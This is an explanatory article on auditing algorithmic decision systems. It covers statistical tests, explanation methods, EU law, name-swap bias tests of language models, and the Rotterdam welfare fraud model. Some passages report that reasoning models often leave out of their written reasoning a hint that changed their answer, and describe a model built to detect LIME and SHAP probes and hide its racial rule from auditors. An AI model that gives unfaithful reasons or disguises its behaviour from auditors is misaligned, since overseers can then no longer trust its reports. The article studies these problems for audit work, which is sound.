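The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each result has to meet a level of 0.25% instead of 5%. This stricter level means that the auditor will miss more real differences. To keep an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 12%, the auditor would need about 7,300 people in each group, nearly twice as many as for a single test.

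It is better to choose a few comparisons beforehand and apply the correction only to those. The auditor can still explore the other groups, as long as she reports the results as leads and tests them on new data. The clustering tool likewise sets aside a fifth of the students for testing.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal

Suppose an auditor compares 500 men with 500 women. The model flags 50 of the men (10%) and 60 of the women (12%). The difference is not statistically significant, and the agency announces that the model treats men and women equally.

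The data don't support this. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, the range of gaps reasonably compatible with the results, runs from about 2 percentage points in favour of women to 6 points against them. The model might flag women and men at the same rate, or it might flag women more than 1.5 times as often. With so few people, an agency could fail to find a significant difference in almost any model, which gives it little incentive to collect more data.

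To support a claim of equality, the auditor must decide beforehand the largest gap between groups that would be too small to matter. She then checks whether the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within that limit. If the limit is 2 percentage points and the true flag rate is 10% in both groups, she needs about 3,900 people per group for an 80% chance of showing equality within the limit, using the usual 90% interval for this kind of test. If she has only 500 per group, she should report that the test was inconclusive.

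In a very large sample, a gap can be statistically significant even if it is too small to matter. In the test data for DUO's second cluster, 18.9% of students in the cluster had a high-risk rating, compared with 20.8% of students outside it. If there were no real difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about twice in a million tests. Yet the gap is only 1.9 percentage points, compared with 35 for the third cluster. The statistically significant disparities in the British model for benefit advances are not necessarily large either. An auditor should therefore always report the size of a gap and the range of uncertainty around it.

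Algorithm Audit used no significance tests on the figures from Statistics Netherlands, because they covered every student who received the grant on the chosen date. That is reasonable for describing what DUO did in 2014, but less so for predicting what the same process would do again, especially in small groups. In 2019, for example, officials selected only about 40 students from the "unknown" category. About 75% of them had a non-European background, compared with 70.7% of those not selected, a difference equivalent to about two of the 40 students.

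## What can an audit establish about an unexplained decision?

Error rates show how a model treats groups, but a person whose application fails usually wants to know what happened in their own case. An auditor who examines such a case asks separately whether she can understand how the model produced its result, whether the official can justify the decision, and whether the person affected can contest it.

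Whether a decision can be explained and whether it can be justified are questions that often have different answers. Anyone with the scoring table for the Dutch student-grant profile can work out a student's risk score by hand, but the agency had no objective justification for the table's criteria.

A refusal can be justified even when nobody can explain why the claim was selected for review. Suppose a model flags a benefit claim, and a caseworker then finds an undeclared account holding £20,000 and refuses the claim. The account justifies the refusal, and the claimant can contest it, for example by showing that the money belongs to her mother. But the account doesn't explain why the model flagged her claim. If the model flags migrants more often than other people with the same finances, an auditor won't discover this by checking whether the refusals were correct. The auditor therefore has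 to treat the selection and the refusal as two decisions and ask for the reasons for each.

### What disclosure can fix

Some decisions are opaque because an organisation keeps its method secret. In the dispute behind *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), the German credit agency SCHUFA told a woman her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but cited trade secrecy when she asked which factors it used and how it weighted them. Disclosure removes this kind of opacity only for whoever receives the information. If SCHUFA showed the formula only to an auditor, the auditor could check the score, but the woman would still not know the factors or their weights.

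Disclosure can also make up for poor records if somebody still has the information. A developer who remembers why her team dropped a feature can write it down. But if an office never stored the data behind a decision, it has nothing to disclose and can only keep better records of future decisions. The Netherlands Court of Audit had this problem with one of the three algorithms it tested in 2020. The organisation had not kept the data, in order to comply with privacy law, so the auditors could not establish whether the algorithm met ethical principles such as fairness. An outside supplier had checked the data before the run, but the auditors couldn't repeat the check.

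A model can be too complex to explain even when it is fully disclosed. A small neural network, which passes its inputs through layers of multiplications and additions, might have 15 inputs and two layers of 100 units. Even a network of this size contains 11,801 internal numbers, far too many to explain in a letter.

Verma and colleagues define auditability separately from explainability, so a system can be auditable without being explainable. An auditor can still measure the network's error rates, confirm which version made a decision, and test whether a different address changes the score.

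### How far the Dutch finding reaches

A black box is a system whose workings are hidden or impossible to follow. In 2021 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that algorithms are "not a black box for us as independent auditors", because its staff had been able to examine and assess them.

The finding is useful evidence against organisations that call their systems too mysterious to audit, but it rests on three algorithms. All three were explainable, which the Court attributes partly to none of them being self-learning. The ministries had also submitted a longer list of their most important algorithms, of which at most 10% were sophisticated. The Court therefore showed that auditors could understand the fairly simple systems the Dutch government mostly used at the time, but this doesn't establish that they could explain any neural network a ministry might buy in 2026.

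The words "for us" also matter. The Court found no easy way for citizens to get information about the algorithms and data. At one agency, even the officials could see only that the algorithm had flagged a problem with an application. The agency withheld the reasons so that officials would make their own checks and not simply follow the computer.

That aim is sensible, since a reason on the screen can steer a caseworker towards one conclusion. But a caseworker who knows that something is wrong may keep looking until she finds it. An auditor could test this by mixing in applications that the algorithm had passed and comparing how many problems caseworkers report in each set.

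### Models that people can read

The simplest way to explain a decision is to use a model that people can read, such as a scoring table, a short decision tree or a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. The auditor can reproduce the software's score by applying each weight to the person's answers. The Dutch inspectors found the wrong drug-misuse weight in OxRec, the tool that predicts reoffending, in this way.

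With such a model, the explanation is the calculation, so the two can't differ. But this works only if the model is small. People can inspect a table with 300 features, but nobody can keep all of it in mind. Górski (2026) also points out in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that even an interpretable model, such as a logistic regression, takes some expertise to understand. For example, a claimant learns very little from reading that her drug misuse has a weight of 0.571.

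For models that people can't read, developers use post-hoc explanations, which they produce after training with a separate method.

### Local surrogate models

A local surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complex one for cases close to the one in question. The best-known method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016. It has four steps:

1. Take one person's record and make thousands of altered copies.
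2. Run the complex model on every copy and note the scores.
3. Fit a simple model to these scores, giving more weight to the copies that are most like the original.
4. Report the simple model's weights as the explanation.

The result depends on how much the copies differ from the original record. Suppose a model's score is 0.20 for claimants with savings below £6,000 and 0.50 for everyone else, and a claimant has £6,500. If her savings vary by up to £400 across the copies, every copy scores 0.50 and the surrogate shows no effect from savings. If they vary by up to £2,000, many copies score 0.20 and savings appear to matter a great deal. Each surrogate describes the model correctly within the range of savings its copies cover.

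An auditor who receives such an explanation should ask for the range and for the surrogate's fidelity, meaning how closely it matches the complex model on new copies. She should also repeat the procedure, because it makes the copies at random, so the weights can change from run to run.

### Shapley values

Shapley values divide a score among the features that produced it. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised the method in 1953 to share the gains of a joint project among the people who took part. Lundberg and Lee adapted it to machine learning in 2017 under the name SHAP.

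Suppose a fraud model gives an applicant with no warning signs a baseline score of 10%. Feature A alone (several recent house moves) raises the score to 30%, and feature B alone (a gap in employment) raises it to 20%. An applicant with both features scores 60%, 50 percentage points above the baseline. How many of those points are due to each feature?

The answer depends on which feature comes first, so the method tries both orders and takes the average.

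| Order | Points added by A | Points added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 30 − 10 = 20 | 60 − 30 = 30 |
| B, then A | 60 − 20 = 40 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

The contributions are 30 points for the house moves and 20 for the employment gap. They always add up to the difference between the score and the baseline. For *n* features, the contribution of feature *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

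*S* is a set of features other than *i*, |*S*| is the number of features in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the score with only those features present. The sum covers every possible *S*. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

The number of sets doubles with each added feature. Amsterdam's welfare model had 15 features, and so 32,768 sets. The sepsis model that Schwarz audited had 190 inputs, and so more than 10⁵⁷ sets. For a model that large, the software can only estimate the values.

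The developer also has to decide what it means for a feature to be absent, because most models need a value for every input. Developers often fill in values from other people's records and average the scores. This can create impossible applicants, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience. If the developer fills in values only from similar people, a feature the model never uses can get a contribution because it is correlated with one the model does use. A large contribution for nationality might therefore mean that the model uses nationality or that it uses a proxy, so the auditor has to ask how the developer filled in the values.

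### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the person's record that would have led to a different result. The software starts from the real record, looks for the smallest change that moves the score across the threshold, and reports it. (Counterfactual fairness uses the same idea to test whether a protected characteristic affects the result.)

If the threshold in the example is 25%, the applicant with both warning signs could be told, "Without the recent house moves, your score would have been 20% and we would not have selected you." She can understand this without mathematics. An auditor can check it by removing the moves from her record and running the model again.

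A decision usually has several possible counterfactuals, and some are more useful than others. Górski gives the example of a rejected borrower who learns that the bank would have approved the loan had he been 50 or younger. He can't change his age, but he might use this information to challenge the bank for age discrimination. If he instead learned that cancelling his credit cards would have been enough, he could get the loan but might never find out about the age rule. The bank chooses which explanation to send, and has a reason to prefer the second.

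A counterfactual also holds only for one version of the model. If the bank retrains its model before the borrower has cancelled his cards, he may do what the letter suggests and still be refused.

### How reliable are the explanations?

Explanation methods often disagree about which features mattered most in a decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues found such disagreements in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), which compared six methods on several data sets, including records of criminal defendants. The data scientists they interviewed had no agreed way to settle these conflicts and tended to rely on rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method.

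Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong. In the savings example, the narrow surrogate gives savings no weight because it measures the effect of a small change. The Shapley value compares the claimant with the average claimant. If five in six claimants have less than £6,000, the average score is 0.25, and the Shapley value for her savings is 25 percentage points. An organisation could try both methods and publish the result it prefers, so an auditor should ask it to choose a method before seeing the results.

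Even a correctly calculated explanation may not answer the question the auditor has. Compare the fraud model above with another one:

| Warning signs present | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 10% |
| House moves only | 30% | 40% |
| Employment gap only | 20% | 30% |
| Both | 60% | 60% |
| Shapley values | 30 and 20 points | 30 and 20 points |

An applicant with both signs gets identical Shapley values from the two models. Without the house moves, she would score 20% in the first model and fall below the 25% threshold. In the second she would score 30%, and the office would still select her. Nobody could tell from the Shapley values whether she would be selected without the house moves.

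Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*. For sufficiently flexible types of model, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a model responds when a feature changes. The methods may still be useful for some models, but an auditor can't assume that they work for the one she is auditing. She can find out what the model does without the house moves by removing them and running it again.

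A dishonest developer can also exploit explanation methods. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built a model that decided by race when it received real records. LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial records, which often look slightly unnatural, so the model could detect most of them and apply a rule based on a harmless feature instead. The explanations mostly pointed to that feature. An auditor who compared the outcomes of real people by race would have found the discrimination.

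Recent work supports using explanations as leads. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) tested methods that mark the words behind a hate-speech classifier's decision. The marks helped detect individual biased predictions but were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) concludes that post-hoc explanations cannot certify fairness. An auditor who finds that a recruitment model gives weight to the word "maternity" has good reason to investigate, but she still has to compare the results for men and women even if no suspicious word appears.

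### Reasons written by language models

When a language model writes a reason for its own recommendation, that reason is another output of the model and may leave out what actually changed the result. A fluent reason can still make the recommendation look easier to explain than a fraud score.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions a hint that changed its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, and looked at the cases in which the hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

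The method is still useful. Suppose an office uses a language model to recommend applicants for interview. The auditor could submit 200 applications twice, changing only the name from one common among the majority to one common among a minority. She would also submit some applications twice unchanged, because a language model can give different answers to the same text. If the recommendation changes much more often when the name is changed than when nothing is, and the written reasons mention only experience and qualifications, she has evidence that the reasons are incomplete, which she would not have found by reading them.

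### Should public bodies use only readable models?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that organisations should stop explaining black boxes when the stakes are high. Her main reason, given in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), is that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful to the model. If it were, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and readers can't tell whether their own case is one of those.

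She also disputes the common belief that readable models are less accurate. With well-structured data and meaningful features, she finds that complex and simple methods often perform about equally well. Her example is a rule that predicts rearrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. The rule was about as accurate as COMPAS, the commercial tool whose wrong predictions ProPublica had compared by race. People can also see that the rule uses age and sex, so they can argue about whether it should.

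One reply to Rudin is that her claim doesn't cover every task. For example, neural networks are much better than scoring tables at recognising cells under a microscope. Rudin accepts that images are harder, and has worked on networks that explain a classification by showing similar parts of known images. Complex models can also have an advantage on tables of measurements, as the sepsis network did when its developers tested it on patients from other hospitals.

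Making a model readable doesn't guarantee better human decisions either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its estimates but worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

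If a fraud model is simple enough to print in a letter, people who commit fraud can also read it and use it to avoid detection. This is a reason to limit who sees the model, but not to choose one that the office itself can't understand.

For systems that select people using a few dozen recorded facts, Rudin's case seems stronger than the replies. She suggests that organisations introducing a black box should have to report how accurately a readable model would do the same task. If a scoring table finds almost as many errors as the neural network, the office would have to explain why the difference is worth the loss of clear reasons.

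In its guide, the Swiss Federal Audit Office similarly asks whether anyone considered if the accuracy achieved justifies the loss of transparency. In the guide's recruitment example, the office chooses a neural network because it can handle complex relationships between an applicant's characteristics. The example doesn't mention a comparison with a simpler model, so an auditor would have to ask for one.

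### When does European law require an explanation?

Under the GDPR, people have special rights when a decision with legal or similarly significant effects is "based solely on automated processing". SCHUFA argued that it made no such decisions, because it only sent information to banks, which decided about loans.

The CJEU disagreed, holding that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU also saw a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would then have no duty to explain the score, and the bank generally couldn't because it lacked the information.

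An auditor can collect evidence on how strongly staff rely on a score. If staff approve only 12 of 1,000 applicants with a low score, the score probably decides the outcome, whereas 300 approvals would suggest that it is one factor among several. As with OxRec, agreement between scores and decisions doesn't by itself prove that the scores influenced the decisions, so the auditor should also check the files for reasons independent of the score.

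In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU decided what the affected person can demand. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The assessment company, Dun & Bradstreet, then sent her a score that suggested very good credit and told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting".

The CJEU ruled that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied, and that complexity did not excuse the company from giving one. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It might be sufficient to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a form of counterfactual explanation.

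An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted the woman to get much more, including the formula, her value on each factor, and a list of other scores to check the calculation against. The CJEU did not require all this. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Member states may not have a blanket rule that excludes trade secrets from disclosure.

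This is a reasonable compromise, but the woman may be unable to verify the explanation she receives. That is a serious weakness, because the information she had already received seemed to contradict the decision. Someone with access to the real calculation has to check that the short explanation is true.

#### The AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to get "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organisation using an AI system, covering the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR rules, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it can cover a decision that a caseworker bases on a score.

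It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the right. Górski therefore concludes that it doesn't cover consumer credit, which has its own rule in the Consumer Credit Directive.

It is uncertain whether anyone can rely on Article 86 yet. Cuatrecasas reports that, for the listed uses, the July 2026 amendment postponed the obligations in sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems to December 2027. Article 86 is in another chapter, but the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in section 1. In the CJEU's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), a Bulgarian court asks whether Article 86 entitles a phone customer to know how a company generated automated invoices. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, found one other case about Article 86 and thought that neither could succeed under it yet.

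#### The duty to give reasons

Public authorities usually have a duty to justify their decisions that predates machine learning and applies whatever technology they use. The Swiss Federal Audit Office notes that authorities must justify their decisions clearly so that people can exercise their right of appeal. "The model gave you a high score" would not meet this standard, because the person could dispute only the model.

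Górski thinks explaining the model is the wrong goal when the explanation is for a member of the public. A judge has to set out the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, but nobody expects her to describe what happened in her brain. If she relies on an expert, she can't just write that the expert decided, and Górski expects the same of a bank that relies on a credit score.

Evidence about how people read technical explanations supports him. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) reports that legal experts found the explanations of a credit decision hard to understand and lacking in information. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on earlier work by Edwards and Veale to make a similar point, that even an accurate list of contributing features is not a meaningful explanation if the person can't use it to contest the decision.

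A person who contests a refusal needs this kind of justification. An auditor looking for discrimination also needs to know how the model selected the cases.

### What an auditor can require as evidence

The auditor can ask for different evidence on each question. The table assumes that she has access to the model and the case files.

| Question | Evidence to request | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Can the auditor understand the result? | For a sample of decisions, the stored inputs, model version, score and threshold; a comparison with a readable model | Recalculate the scores, then change one input at a time and run the model again |
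| Can the official justify the decision? | The reasons in the file, the legal rule, and the grounds for using each feature | Cover the score and see whether the remaining reasons still support the decision |
| Can the person contest it? | The letter, any explanation sent on request, and records of objections and their outcomes | Ask people outside the office what they would dispute after reading the letter, then follow some real objections to the end |

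If the organisation relies on a post-hoc explanation method, it should record the method, its settings and baseline, and explain why the method suits the question. The auditor can then repeat the calculation and try another method. If the results differ on a feature, she should report both and test that feature directly.

An auditor can check large numbers of counterfactual letters, which tell rejected applicants what would have changed the result. She might take 50 letters, make the stated change to each applicant's record and run the version of the model that made the decision. If 12 applicants are still rejected, about a quarter of the letters in the sample were false. This test works even if the model is a neural network that nobody can interpret.

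Sometimes the auditor will find no reason for a decision, because the office kept no inputs and the official wrote only that the system had flagged the case. She can report that the authority made a decision without being able to give reasons for it, which is itself a failure if the law requires them, but she can't infer that the decision was wrong or discriminatory.

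## How much access does an auditor need?

What an auditor can establish depends on the access that the audited body or the law gives her. She can compare selection rates between groups using only a list of results and each person's group. To retrain the model, she needs its code and data. To learn why the developers left out a feature, she needs to talk to someone who was there.

### Levels of access

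*Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms* (Akula and Garibay, 2021) describes seven levels of access. They range from working with checklists, without access to the algorithm, to white-box access, where the auditor sees everything about the model. The table below uses a simpler scale, in which each row adds to the one above.

| Access | Questions it can answer | Questions it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
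| Outputs alone, such as a list of the people selected and their groups | Does the system select some groups more often? | Would a person have got another result if one fact had been different? |
| Unlimited queries | Does changing a name, age or address change the result? | How does the system treat the people who really apply? |
| Real records and outcomes | Do error rates differ between groups, and have they got worse? | What causes the errors? |
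| The model file | Which features does the model use, and does it reproduce past scores? | Why did the model learn to use them? |
| Code and training data | Does the software match its specification, and did the developers train it on suitable cases? | Do staff use the system as its developers intended? |
| Staff and working documents | Who approved the system, and how do people act on its scores? | Anything that nobody recorded or remembers |

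Auditors often have one kind of access without another. Norway's auditors had documents and the project teams' answers but ran no tests, while a researcher with a public chatbot has unlimited queries and nothing else. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, therefore treat information about how people built and use a system as a separate kind of access, which they call "outside-the-box". This seems better than ranking it as the lowest level of access, as Akula and Garibay do, because such information can reveal faults that an auditor with only the model file would miss.

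### Paired applications

Black-box access is enough for one of the best-known tests for discrimination. The auditor submits two applications that differ only in a signal of group membership, such as the applicant's name, and compares the results.

The method comes from field experiments on human employers. In 2001 and 2002, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés to more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago. According to NBER's *Employers' Replies to Racial Names* (2003), applicants with white-sounding names had to send about 10 résumés to get one reply, while those with African American-sounding names had to send about 15. The researchers had assigned the names at random, so differences in qualifications could not explain the gap. They measured only replies, not job offers or wages.

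For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2021), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 large companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. The average gap between men and women was not significant, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. An auditor who pools all the results for a hiring model could miss this kind of discrimination if the model favours men for some jobs and women for others.

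#### Tests of language models

Researchers now run this experiment on language models by asking them to screen applicants. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) matched fictitious candidates with about 6,000 real American job postings and asked fourteen models whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in name.

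GPT-3.5, released in 2023, gave the two candidates different answers in 1,396 pairs. In 953 of these, it invited only the candidate with the White-sounding name, and in 443, only the one with the Black-sounding name. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. If the names made no difference, the 1,396 pairs would split roughly evenly, and a split this uneven would almost never occur by chance. None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured White-sounding names. Nine favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of these results are no longer significant after a correction for multiple tests.

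Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, also found that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates. They suspect that developers' efforts to correct bias caused this.

An auditor who tests a model only with short instructions can miss bias that appears when the request is more realistic. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models short instructions to screen résumés fairly, and found hardly any bias. They then added realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, or told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these changes, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

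Other results show the opposite gap or none. HR Dive reports that in a 2024 study with 550 real résumés, three models preferred names associated with White people in 85% of cases, but names associated with women in only 11%. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five current models. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In yes-or-no decisions, the gap between Black-sounding and White-sounding names was 0.2 percentage points, and the confidence interval excluded gaps larger than half a percentage point. This is strong evidence about those requests, but the researchers built them from only twelve basic profiles in each field.

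Even tests of one model can disagree. Three teams compared men and women using GPT-3.5:

| Study | What the model had to provide | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* | A score from 0 to 100 | Women scored 0.45 points higher |
| Gao and colleagues | A yes or no to an interview | Men got a yes more often, by 1.9 percentage points |
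| Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name* | A salary estimate | Men's estimates were 1.0% to 1.4% higher |

An and colleagues used about 361,000 fictitious résumés and also found that Black men scored only 0.30 points lower than white men. But if an employer accepted everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants would pass. Compared with a similar white man's, a Black man's chance would be 1.4 percentage points lower and a Black woman's 1.7 points higher. A test that combined Black men and women could miss both effects. In their later summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025), An and colleagues report that all five models they tested gave women higher scores, and most gave Black men lower ones.

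Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. All five models gave the male versions higher average salaries, by 1.0% to 2.8%. But the versions also differed in their descriptions, which used words like "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. In a follow-up with 300 résumés, the researchers swapped the descriptions and tested four models, each in the role of an ordinary recruiter and of a senior expert. The "male" descriptions raised the salary estimate in all eight cases, while the male name, title and pronouns raised it significantly in only four.

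Much of the gap therefore came from wording. It can still be harmful, because if men and women tend to describe themselves differently, the wording is a proxy for gender.

The 2025 and 2026 studies show little sign of a large, consistent bias against Black applicants in current models. But the gaps vary so much with the task that an auditor can't clear an employer's system by citing a study of the same model. None of the studies tested a system that an employer was using. To test one, an auditor would need the employer to supply its instructions, settings and job advertisements.

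Paired tests also miss indirect discrimination. If a model marks down CVs with career gaps, changing the name from "James" to "Emily" does not change the score, because both CVs have the same gap. The model passes, yet it may reject far more women, who more often take time off to care for children.

### Why these tests are hard to repeat

A second auditor may get a different result because she words the request differently. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that inclusive language in a job advertisement led models to favour non-White candidates, while language about cultural fit put them at a disadvantage. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports an experiment with 14.8 million prompts in which the size and even the direction of the measured bias depended on how the researchers signalled a person's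 group. An auditor who signals race by changing names might therefore get a different result from one who adds membership of a Black engineers' society.

The order of candidates can also affect the result. When Vohra and Ravikiran had models rank four applicants, being listed first had an effect at least comparable to any group difference they measured. One of their reworded tests also seemed to reverse the result for Black applicants, but the groups had received different applications. When they compared the groups on the same applications, the difference disappeared.

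Models also change or disappear. Keita and colleagues could not include GPT-3.5 in their follow-up because it was no longer available. Successors can behave differently. In tests of OpenAI models by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 favoured White-sounding names by 2.1 points, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black-sounding names by 0.6, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap.

The same model can give different answers to identical requests. In a check reported in *BiAxisBias* (2026), researchers sent each request three times and got unstable answers in 20 of 320 cases.

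Free-text answers also have to be turned into data. When a model answered "$85,000–$95,000", Keita and colleagues recorded $90,000, and they discarded answers with several competing amounts. In the follow-up, 229 answers from the model Llama gave a salary and then broke off partway through a justification. With these answers included, the male name and pronouns raised the senior expert's estimate by $1,731. Excluding the affected résumés increased that figure by about a third, to $2,335. Both choices are defensible, so the auditor should decide on the rule beforehand and keep the original answers so that others can repeat the counting even if the model no longer exists.

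### Inside Rotterdam's fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, the city of Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by risk of fraud. Each year, the city selected about 1,000 of those with the highest scores for investigation. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years obtaining the material it needed to test the model. Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam handed over a model.

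The city released the source code, a list of the model's 315 variables, performance reports and eventually the model file. It refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each variable instead. The file with the charts turned out to contain the individual records, without names or postcodes. The city said this should not have happened and asked the journalists to delete the data. They used it for their tests and decided to delete it after publication.

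They tested each variable in two ways. First they compared the scores of real groups, such as parents and people without children, to see how each group fared. Then they made two copies of all the records, marked everyone as a parent in one and as a non-parent in the other, and ran both through the model to see whether it responded to parenthood itself. They counted the top 10% of scores as high risk.

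Parents appeared in the high-risk group almost 1.7 times as often as their share of the records would suggest. When the journalists changed only parenthood, giving everyone one child, the figure fell to 1.09. Most of the disparity therefore came from other facts that tend to go with being a parent, such as a past relationship.

Changing only a person's gender from male to female made them 1.25 times as likely to be flagged as high-risk. Changing all the Dutch-proficiency variables from strong to poor made them 2.2 times as likely. The journalists cared most about these variables because language can act as a proxy for ethnic origin. When they combined several characteristics, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man to be flagged.

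With only a list of the people selected, an auditor might have noticed that it contained many parents, but she couldn't have told how much parenthood itself contributed to their selection. With unlimited queries and realistic records, she could have repeated the copying test, since it uses only the model's scores. Access to the code still improved the test, because Lighthouse Reports used the code and the records to identify more than 130 rules that link variables, such as that a parent must have at least one child. Without these rules, an auditor might have tested the model on records that couldn't describe a real person.

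Auditors could not have discovered some of the other findings by querying the model, however many queries they ran. The code included a script for checking whether the model over-selected people by gender, age, district or relationship status, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script. The training data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample would have included about 880. Age was the most important variable in the model, and younger people got higher scores based on very few examples.

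Even with all this material, the journalists could not calculate error rates, such as whether the model wrongly flagged women more often than men, because the city withheld the outcomes of past investigations. The city retrained the model every year, and the results apply only to the version it used in 2020 and 2021. Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said that its own tests had led to similar conclusions. It had changed the variables four times before it stopped using the model.

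### The argument against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. They start from the number of possible inputs. If each of Rotterdam's 315 variables had only two values, there would be more than 10⁹⁴ possible records. Testing can prove that a failure exists, but it can't rule out failures among the records the auditor didn't try. With access to the code and training data, she can work out where to look for failures.

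She also can't test the parts of a system separately. If a recruitment tool rejects an application, she may not know whether the language model rejected it or an ordinary filter removed it before it reached the model. Her results depend on the inputs she chooses, and a developer who knows her test cases can fix those cases without fixing the underlying fault. Explanations based only on inputs and outputs can also mislead her. Finally, a list of failures offers little help in repairing the system.

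Research by Karvonen and Marks illustrates what white-box access can add. They found patterns in a model's internal activity that corresponded to race and gender, and neutralised them. The gaps in interview rates usually fell below one percentage point and always below 2.5. The method also reduced the bias caused by mentioning a historically Black college on an otherwise anonymous résumé. Reading the models' written reasoning would not have helped an auditor, because it justified the biased decisions in neutral-sounding terms.

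Much of the evidence that Casper and colleagues cite concerns large generative models, such as how to find the rare inputs that make a chatbot produce harmful text. White-box methods are powerful for this but matter less for a model that scores benefit claims. For such systems, their strongest argument is that auditors need code, data and documents. The journalists found Rotterdam's unused script in the code, and the Dutch inspectors used a version history to show that the probation service's formulas had been wrong since 2018.

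### Trade secrets, privacy and security

The main arguments for black-box access are that it is useful and less risky. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum an audit needs. Queries give concrete evidence of how a particular system would behave in practice, and they work on any type of model. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more, so it doesn't contradict Casper and colleagues as directly as the titles suggest. Google took a stronger position when it lobbied the European Union over the AI Act in 2021. It claimed there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

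Developers worry that an auditor could leak a model that was expensive to build. Casper and colleagues reply that a company's own employees may be a greater risk, since competitors regularly recruit them. This is plausible for a large AI company, but less plausible for a small supplier whose auditor also works for its main competitor.

Privacy is a harder problem because the secrets belong to other people. A welfare recipient whose file is in the training data has not agreed to let an auditor read it, and penalizing the auditor would not undo a leak. Fraud models also raise a security problem, since people who know the rules can avoid detection.

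One way to reduce these risks is for the auditor to work in a secure room on the developer's premises, where she can examine the whole model but can't take it away. Casper and colleagues compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. Using a secure room costs more than remote testing, and the auditor has to travel.

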